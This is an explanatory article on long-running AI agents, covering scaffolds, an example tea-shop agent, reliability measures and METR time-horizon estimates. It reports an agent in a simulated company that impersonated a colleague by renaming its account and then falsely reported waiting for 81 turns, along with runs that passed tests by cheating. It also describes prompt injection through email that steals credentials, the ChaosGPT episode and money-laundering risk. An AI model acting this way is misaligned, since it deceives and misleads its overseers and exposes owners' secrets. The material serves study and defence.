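# Long-running autonomous AI agents with open-ended goals such as making money: reliability, scaffolding and oversight

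## What a long-running AI agent is and how a scaffold runs it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, so the model can choose the next one. On its own, a language model only produces text. The software acts on that text, for example by placing orders, sending emails, making payments or changing files. A long-running agent repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times, over hours or months, with little supervision. Its goal may be narrow, such as fixing a bug in a program, or open-ended, such as making money.

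The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies everything it works with.

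### One order, from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes step by step the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The same loop would work for an agent whose owner has connected it to an online tea shop's stock records, email account and payment card, and told it to run the shop and make money.

On Monday morning the scaffold assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains the owner's instruction, a description of each available tool, the notes saved from earlier days and a record of recent steps. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that requests one tool, a stock lookup for green tea. The lookup happens only when the scaffold reads this request and queries the database. The scaffold then adds the result (30 tins) to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.

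In its second reply, the model requests last week's sales, which come to 42 tins, or six a day. At that rate, the stock will last five days. In its third, it requests the supplier's price list, which lists tins at €5 each, or €4.50 for orders of fifty or more, with delivery in four days. In its fourth, it requests an order of 60 tins for €270. The scaffold checks the total against the owner's €300 limit, sends the order because it is under the limit, and adds the supplier's confirmation to the prompt. In its fifth reply, the model saves a note that 60 tins are due on Friday. The sixth reply is an ordinary message to the owner with no tool request, so the loop stops.

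That is six model calls for one reorder. A shop that restocks twenty products a week would need more than 6,000 calls a year for restocking alone.

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with each call, so the prompt grows until it nears the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. The stopping rule suits a coding agent, which can finish a repair and report back, better than an agent running a shop, where the work never ends. Something outside the model has to restart the shop agent's loop, perhaps a timer, an incoming email or a script. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists keeping the agent going until it meets its goal among the ordinary components of a scaffold.

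### The parts of a scaffold

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four things software must have to count as a scaffold: the loop, an interface to tools, active management of what the model reads, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. Real scaffolds divide these into smaller parts.

Tools are the actions the scaffold makes available to the agent. The tea agent can look up stock and place orders because someone wrote a tool for each. Without a tool for changing prices, it cannot change them through the scaffold, whatever text the model produces. The working context is the text the model receives at a given step. Since space is limited and irrelevant text can mislead the model, the scaffold selects what to include. It would probably include this week's sales but leave out last spring's delivery complaints.

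Stored notes are kept outside the context window, in files or a database, so that facts from one session are available in the next. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives progress logs as a typical example. Without the note about Friday's delivery, a new session on Wednesday, which no longer has Monday's conversation, could order the same tea again.

A scaffold can summarize a conversation that has grown too long. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the conversation's length after each tool result and, if it exceeds a threshold, compacts the conversation by replacing the old text with a shorter version. This always loses some detail, and nobody can know in advance which details a later step will need. To address this, Anthropic's hosted service, described in *Scaling Managed Agents*, keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and the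 scaffold can fetch earlier passages from it.

Checks compare the model's reports with what happened. A coding agent's scaffold can run the program's tests. In the shop, a few lines of ordinary code could confirm that an order number exists at the supplier before the agent records the tea as bought. Limits cap the resources a run can use, such as steps, clock time and computing power. An agent with a payment card needs separate budgets for the shop's purchases and for model calls.

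Permissions determine which actions the agent can take without a person's approval. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives as examples the commands that need approval and the folders the agent may write to. Some permissions exist only as text, which a model can misread or disregard. Codex, for example, puts a message in the prompt that describes when to ask the user before running a command. Other permissions are enforced by code, like the €300 limit. If the model had requested 100 tins for €450, the scaffold would have held the order for the owner, however the model justified it. Codex also isolates its own command-line tool from the rest of the machine, but Bolin says this isolation does not cover tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own limits.

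An email from a stranger may contain text written to look like an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. A model that follows it could give away any secret it can access, including passwords and payment credentials. Anthropic therefore stores credentials in a separate vault. When the model asks to use an outside service, an intermediary program fetches the credential and makes the call, so the model never handles the credential itself.

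Scaffolds also become outdated quickly. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as its context window filled, so it added resets to counter this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, which made the resets unnecessary. Scaffolds in turn influence models. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers now train leading models with particular scaffolds in the loop. A test result therefore describes a model and scaffold in combination. Most published descriptions of scaffolds come from coding, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* treats their suitability for other kinds of sustained work as a hypothesis. Experiments are needed to establish whether memory and checks help.

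### What "make money" leaves out

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) writes a task specification as $S = (G, I, A, B)$, where $G$ is a test of the outcome, $I$ is the set of rules that must hold throughout, $A$ is the set of actions the agent may take, and $B$ is a budget. The tea shop example shows how much of this an open-ended goal leaves out.

| Element | "Keep green tea in stock until 31 December" (with the owner's written limits) | "Make money" |
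|---|---|---|
| Outcome, G | At least one tin available every day until that date | No amount and no date; revenue, profit and cash in hand are all possible readings |
| Rules, I | Buy only from the present supplier | Nothing on tax, consumer law, advertising claims or promises to customers |
| Actions, A | Read stock and sales records; place orders | Nothing on borrowing, hiring, opening accounts or betting the cash on shares |
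| Budget, B | €300 an order | Nothing on how much the agent may lose, or spend on model calls |

The narrow task also has obvious steps: count, compare and order. An agent told to "make money" has to work out its own steps, starting with what kind of business to be in. Making money also has no natural end, so the agent still has the same goal after a profitable month.

Feedback on the agent's decisions comes late and is hard to trace to a single cause. The order for 60 tins may look sensible on Monday, but the agent can only judge it by sales over the next ten days. If sales fall, the cause could be the weather, a rival's discount or a badly worded listing that the agent wrote a fortnight earlier. A failed software test, by comparison, can show where the fault is within seconds.

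A human manager told to "make money" would infer most of the limits in the right-hand column from the law, the customs of the trade and the risk of being sacked. The owner relies on these without writing them down. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it within policy, where every action was authorised and every rule was followed. When the only instruction is "make money", an observer has no agreed list of rules for judging whether the agent stayed within policy.

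One unstated rule concerns where money comes from. Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its holders can use it as if it were lawful. An agent that can open accounts and forward payments could take part in it, with or without its owner's knowledge. One defence is the identity checks that banks, exchanges and platforms run on their customers.

### Capability, reliability, autonomy and length of run

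How long an agent can run, how capable it is and whether it is safe to leave alone are separate properties, but people often assume that a long-running agent is capable and that a capable agent is safe to leave alone.

Capability is how well an agent can do a task, and reliability is how dependably it does it. Developers usually measure capability by an agent's average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability (whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (a bound on the damage when it does fail). A highly capable agent can be poor on all four, while a weaker one can be dependable within a narrow range, such as a tea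 agent that can reorder from only one supplier and never gets the order wrong.

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, and its developers can set it independently of capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mostly watches. In the tea shop, the owner approves every order if the purchase limit is zero and becomes an observer if it is high enough, even though the model and tools stay the same. Feng and colleagues also describe an agent that runs all day in the background with access only to a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous but able to do almost nothing. Most evaluations of autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks,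 according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

The length of a run is hard to define because one can count model calls, tool calls, words processed, hours or changes to the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage. A long run can also be a sign of trouble, since repeated failures may stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. Clock time is a poor measure of autonomy because, as Anthropic observes, a better model may finish the same work sooner. Time horizons rate tasks by how long a human expert would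 need, so they measure difficulty rather than the agent's running time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures distinguish an agent that can do a task from one that does it every time. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all of k separate attempts at the same task succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

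Suppose the tea agent reconciles a month's invoices correctly 80% of the time, so its pass@1 is 0.8. Over three independent attempts, the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.99. Pass@3 is enough when the owner wants one good slogan out of three drafts, but the books have to be right every time, so pass^3 is the relevant measure for them.

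Testers do not know the true rate and must estimate it. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. Four successes in five trials give 4/10 for k = 3, lower than the 0.51 that comes from simply cubing 0.8. Cubing amounts to drawing the same trial more than once, and a repeated success is not fresh evidence.

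For a set of tasks, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) requires pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to be computed for each task and then averaged. If one task always succeeds and another succeeds 40% of the time, the average success rate is 0.7, and its cube is 0.34, but the correct pass^3 is the average of 1 and 0.064, or 0.53. Difficulty also varied between tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026). In eight runs of its auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.69 for succeeding on one attempt, 0.54 for succeeding on all three and 0.82 for succeeding on at least one of three. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two scores would have been about 0.33 and 0.97. The model passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, which is better for an owner who can find out which tasks are which.

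Neither measure describes a single long run. pass^k is meant for fresh attempts that do not affect one another, but in a long run, earlier steps affect later ones. In the tea shop, for example, Wednesday's order depends on Monday's note.

### From AutoGPT to teams of agents

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, on 30 March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on. The project was described as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". The user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals, and the software then called the model in a loop, with web search and files as tools. One early prompt gave the model the role of an entrepreneur, limited its memory to about 6,000 words, ruled out help from the user and asked for simple strategies "with no legal complications".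 A "continuous mode" removed the need for the user's approval, and users were warned that it "may cause your AI to run forever". AutoGPT often repeated the same subtask endlessly, and users paid for every call to the model.

About a week after the release, a user ran ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent in continuous mode with goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet nuclear bomb from 1961, and tried to enlist a second AI agent, which refused. When the article was written, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The agent had neither the capability nor the tools to come close to destroying humanity.

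OpenClaw runs far better models in a similar loop. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal, and can access email, calendars and other accounts. By March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of public interest. Axios' *The bot population bomb* described it as part of a wider boom that also included Moltbook, a discussion forum for agents, and Gas Town, Steve Yegge's system for running dozens of coding agents that monitor one another's work. OpenClaw 2.0 followed in August 2026 with easier installation and sessions that several people can share, but users still had to turn on its isolated environment for untrusted code themselves.

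Developers have since come to commonly build long-running agents as teams. In one design from Anthropic, a planner, a generator and an evaluator write software together over several hours and pass context between sessions in written documents. In the tea shop, one agent might forecast sales, a second place the orders and a third review both. Each would work partly from text that another had written, so a wrong stock count could pass from the forecast into an order. Wang and colleagues warn that a false assumption can persist in memory, be reused by another agent, and lead to an action that restoring a backup cannot undo.

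## How success falls as tasks get longer: models and timed tests

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest model, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of how the other steps went, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$.

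At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. Restocking the tea shop for a year takes more than 6,000 model calls. An agent that got 99.9% of those calls right would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of finishing the year without an error, while one that got 99.99% right would have a 55% chance.

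The same formula, turned round, gives the number of steps an agent can manage at a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s$ at 50%, an agent can manage about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to warn against judging progress by short tests. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% gains half a percentage point on a single-step test, which looks like stagnation, but it can complete tasks twice as long.

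### A half-life for agents

Counting steps is awkward because steps have no standard size. One model call may look up a price and the next may write a whole program. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring tasks by human working time instead, and assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work that the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

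$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so $T_{50}$ is in effect the agent's half-life. The formula is $p^n$ again, with the steps made as small as one likes.

An agent with a $T_{50}$ of 16 hours, or two working days, has about a 4% risk of failing in each hour of human work. Rearranging the formula gives $t = T_{50} \times \log_2(1/s)$ as the length of the longest task it can complete at a success rate $s$. That is about 5.2 hours for 80% success and about 14 minutes for 99%. On a 40-hour task, which is two and a half half-lives, the agent succeeds about 18% of the time.

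An owner who wants a rough prototype might therefore give this agent two days' work, but one who needs accounts done correctly 99% of the time would need to limit it to tasks of a quarter of an hour. The ratio between these two lengths is the same for every agent that follows the formula. If the half-life doubles every seven months, an agent reaches 99% success on tasks of a given length about three and a half years after it reaches 50%.

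Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed. He offered the formula as a rough fit to one set of tests, mostly software tasks, and left open whether it would hold elsewhere.

### Repairs, clusters and the effect of earlier mistakes

Agents can repair some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent goes wrong at 1% of steps, but notices and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes before they do harm. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Having several copies of a model vote on each step can also correct errors. Whether repair is possible depends on the task. An agent that orders 600 tins of tea instead of 60 can cancel the order if it reads the confirmation in time, but not after the supplier has shipped the tea and refused returns.

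Mistakes can also cluster in certain runs. For example, an agent might make mistakes on 1% of steps on average, but on only 0.1% in half of its runs and 1.9% in the other half. It would complete 100 steps without a mistake in about 90% of the low-error runs and 15% of the high-error ones, or 53% overall. Someone who knew only the average error rate would predict 37%.

One possible cause of clusters is that a model's own mistakes stay in the text it reads next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than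 half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong totals, the models did worse than at the start, so the length of the text explained part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less prone to it. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next piece of text, because after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

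Earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Self-conditioning of this kind probably matters less for the leading agents of 2026, because they run on thinking models. But the experiment covered only models available in 2025, and an error in a running total is unusually easy to fix because every number needed to recalculate it is still in the conversation. It is harder to fix a mistake like promising a customer the wrong delivery date and then planning the week's orders around it.

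### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the evidence on how success falls as tasks get longer comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results.

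METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. A program can check each result, so every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Skilled people with an average of about five years' relevant experience then do the tasks against the clock, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR paid them extra for speed or success, according to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and counted an attempt as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks that no one completed successfully, METR uses an estimate.

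To test an agent, METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, chooses one, and then runs the agent six separate times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating, and the reviewers correct those runs' scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

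$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which works out as $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. To get a margin of error, METR redraws the tasks and runs at random many times and fits the curve again each time.

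### Why a single risk per hour does not fit

If Opus 4.6 had a constant risk of failing throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. Its estimated 80% horizon is 70 minutes, less than a third of that prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, came closer, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes compared with a predicted 19.

METR's results for GPT-5 are harder to reconcile with constant risk. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

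Constant risk predicts a very different pattern, with a mix of successes and failures on most tasks. GPT-5 would have a 63% chance of succeeding in each run of a 90-minute task, and about a 7% chance of succeeding in all six runs. On a three-hour task, it would have a 40% chance in each run and about a 5% chance of failing all six. So on tasks from 90 minutes to three hours long, it should have had a perfect record on at most 7% and failed every run on at most 5%. METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, which would make complete failure on a task even rarer.

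The risk therefore depends heavily on the task as well as its length. GPT-5 can easily do some two-hour tasks, but others contain something it cannot do. Retrying is worthwhile on tasks with mixed results, but if GPT-5 has failed a task six times, it is unlikely to succeed in six more tries.

Differences between tasks also explain why success falls more slowly than constant risk predicts once tasks get very long. An agent that is ten hours into a task without failing is probably working on one of the easier ones, so its risk in the eleventh hour is lower than the average risk in the first. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^K}$, in which the risk falls over time if $K$ is less than 1. $K$ was below 1 for every model, and about 0.6 for most of them. For the human testers it was about 0.4, so their success fell more slowly on long tasks. People may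 be better at recovering from a failed subtask, although pooling testers of different abilities would produce the same pattern. The result persuaded Ord that the risk is not constant.

The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% mark. These are the predictions of three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Curve | Length for 80% success | Length for 99% success | Success on a 40-hour task |
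|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 18% |
| Weibull, K = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 30% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 27 seconds | 37% |

The constant-risk model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The figures for 99% success are little better than guesses whichever curve is used. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty ones. If design errors made 2% of the tasks in a test impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

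In March 2026, METR compared several curves by hiding groups of related tasks and predicting the results. Its usual curve and the Weibull did about equally well. A version that gave every model the same slope predicted best, which suggests that the slope fitted to any one model is mostly noise.

### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, released that year, had a horizon of two seconds. The table shows some later estimates. Those for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

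| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

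In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Progress looked faster on the new collection. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since the start of 2023, compared with 165 days on the old collection, and every 89 days since the start of 2024, compared with 109. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones.

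Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated the pace. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that figure literally, because the collection has few very long tasks and the lengths of many of those are estimates.

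By May the tests were too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When an agent passes nearly every task, the test gives only a lower bound on its time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a harder set of evaluations that METR published on 20 November 2026. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every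 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would be two and a half times the 16 hours that METR could vouch for in May.

### How far an estimate can move

METR itself has published the most detailed criticism of these numbers. Its March 2026 analysis found that a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole curve. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so when an agent fails some of them, the fitted curve flattens and crosses the 50% line later. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

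The human timings are rough too. METR calculated that four out of five individual timings lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four out of five researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably there because someone overestimated them. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the correction.

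A handful of tasks can also change the result. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 does especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve.

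The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short by about as much as one person differs from another. Such an error would shift every model's horizon by the same proportion, so it would not change the growth rate. The doubling time could change, however, if METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for.

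A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the gap between the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies in this 2-to-30-minute range.

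### From tidy tasks to real work

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. METR's agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human testers came to each task without background knowledge, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knew the project might have finished much sooner, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't describe what an experienced employee could do in 16 hours.

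METR also counts work as a long task only if its parts are connected. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, reordering tea for a year is a short task that the agent has to get right many times, so the formula $p^n$ is a better guide than a time horizon. Developing a new range of products over a year, with each decision depending on the result of the last, would be closer to a long task.

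Almost all of METR's older tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR's later work found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. For an agent told to make money, the only automatic test is the bank balance.

The evaluations of November 2026 included work that depends more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own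 work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results concern research, but choosing what to sell also depends on judgment.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in the course of their jobs, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are based on how long a person would take. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those writing complex code for running finished models.

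These rates are well below those expected from METR's tests. On METR's curve, with the slope found for Opus 4.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 83% of three-hour tasks. On the same curve, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of only 2.3 hours. OpenAI's researchers may describe tasks less fully than METR does, and they may hand over harder work as the agents improve. Even so, an owner has good reason not to assume that an agent's time horizon will hold for ordinary work.

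It is harder to say how fast the agents at OpenAI are improving, because the estimate depends on how success falls with task length. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, the rise in success rate from 23% to 46% on three-hour tasks means the 50% horizon went from 1.4 hours to 2.7, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. On METR's flatter curve, the horizon went from 24 minutes to 2.3 hours, a doubling time of less than three months.

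In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) concludes that progress on real work is much slower than forecasters believe. Naam compares the length of task that agents can complete with 80% success in OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons that others have extrapolated from METR's results using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

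The figure of 12 minutes is close to the 80% horizon of 14 minutes that METR's curve gives for a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and a slope of 0.6. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about 50 minutes. Real research tasks seem to vary in difficulty at least as much as METR's tasks do, and agents fail at them sooner.

Even so, part of the gap Naam found may come from the comparison itself. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general score, not measured, and METR's tests could not reliably measure even a 50% horizon of that length until November. Naam also responds to the objection that some tasks in the companies' data are impossible. Impossible tasks affect an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over cannot be done as described, no agent will reach 80% at any length.

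## Repeated-run experiments: consistency, breakdown and false success

An agent that passes half its tests may pass the same half every time or pass each test about half the time. Both cases give about the same score, so researchers run every task repeatedly and report pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at customer-service tasks for a shop, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded reliably on a sizeable minority of the tasks and only sometimes or never on the rest.

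### Longer tasks and different kinds of work

Khanal, Tao and Zhou studied how reliability changes as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four bands by how long a person would need. Each combination of band and subject had 33 tasks. Ten open models, which anyone can download, attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds. Of the 23,760 planned runs, 23,392 finished. A run ended when the agent declared the task done or reached the 70-step limit.

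Each task had three to six parts, and an agent earned partial credit for the parts it got right:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{part } i \text{ correct}],$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. For a task about a slow database query, finding the cause was worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the supplied tests 0.20. These are the average scores of the ten models with the simpler scaffold:

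| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes–2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Programming scores halved, while document scores hardly changed. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, but a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Human working time, which the half-life model relies on, is therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

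The models fully completed 76% of tasks in the shortest band and 52% in the longest. The three best models (DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) completed about 80% of the longest tasks, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 8%. Despite its title, the paper reports pass@1 and partial credit in its tables, and the pass^k results are in the data released with it.

Eight of the ten models Khanal and colleagues tested did better on longer tasks than a constant risk per step would predict, although the researchers conclude that success falls faster than that. They treat tasks in the 30-minute-to-two-hour band as four times as long as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so it should have passed $0.758^4$, or 33%, of the longer ones, but it passed 22%. By the same calculation, Mistral 24B should have passed 30%, but it passed 63%. The overall pattern looks more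 like METR's, in which success falls more slowly than constant risk predicts.

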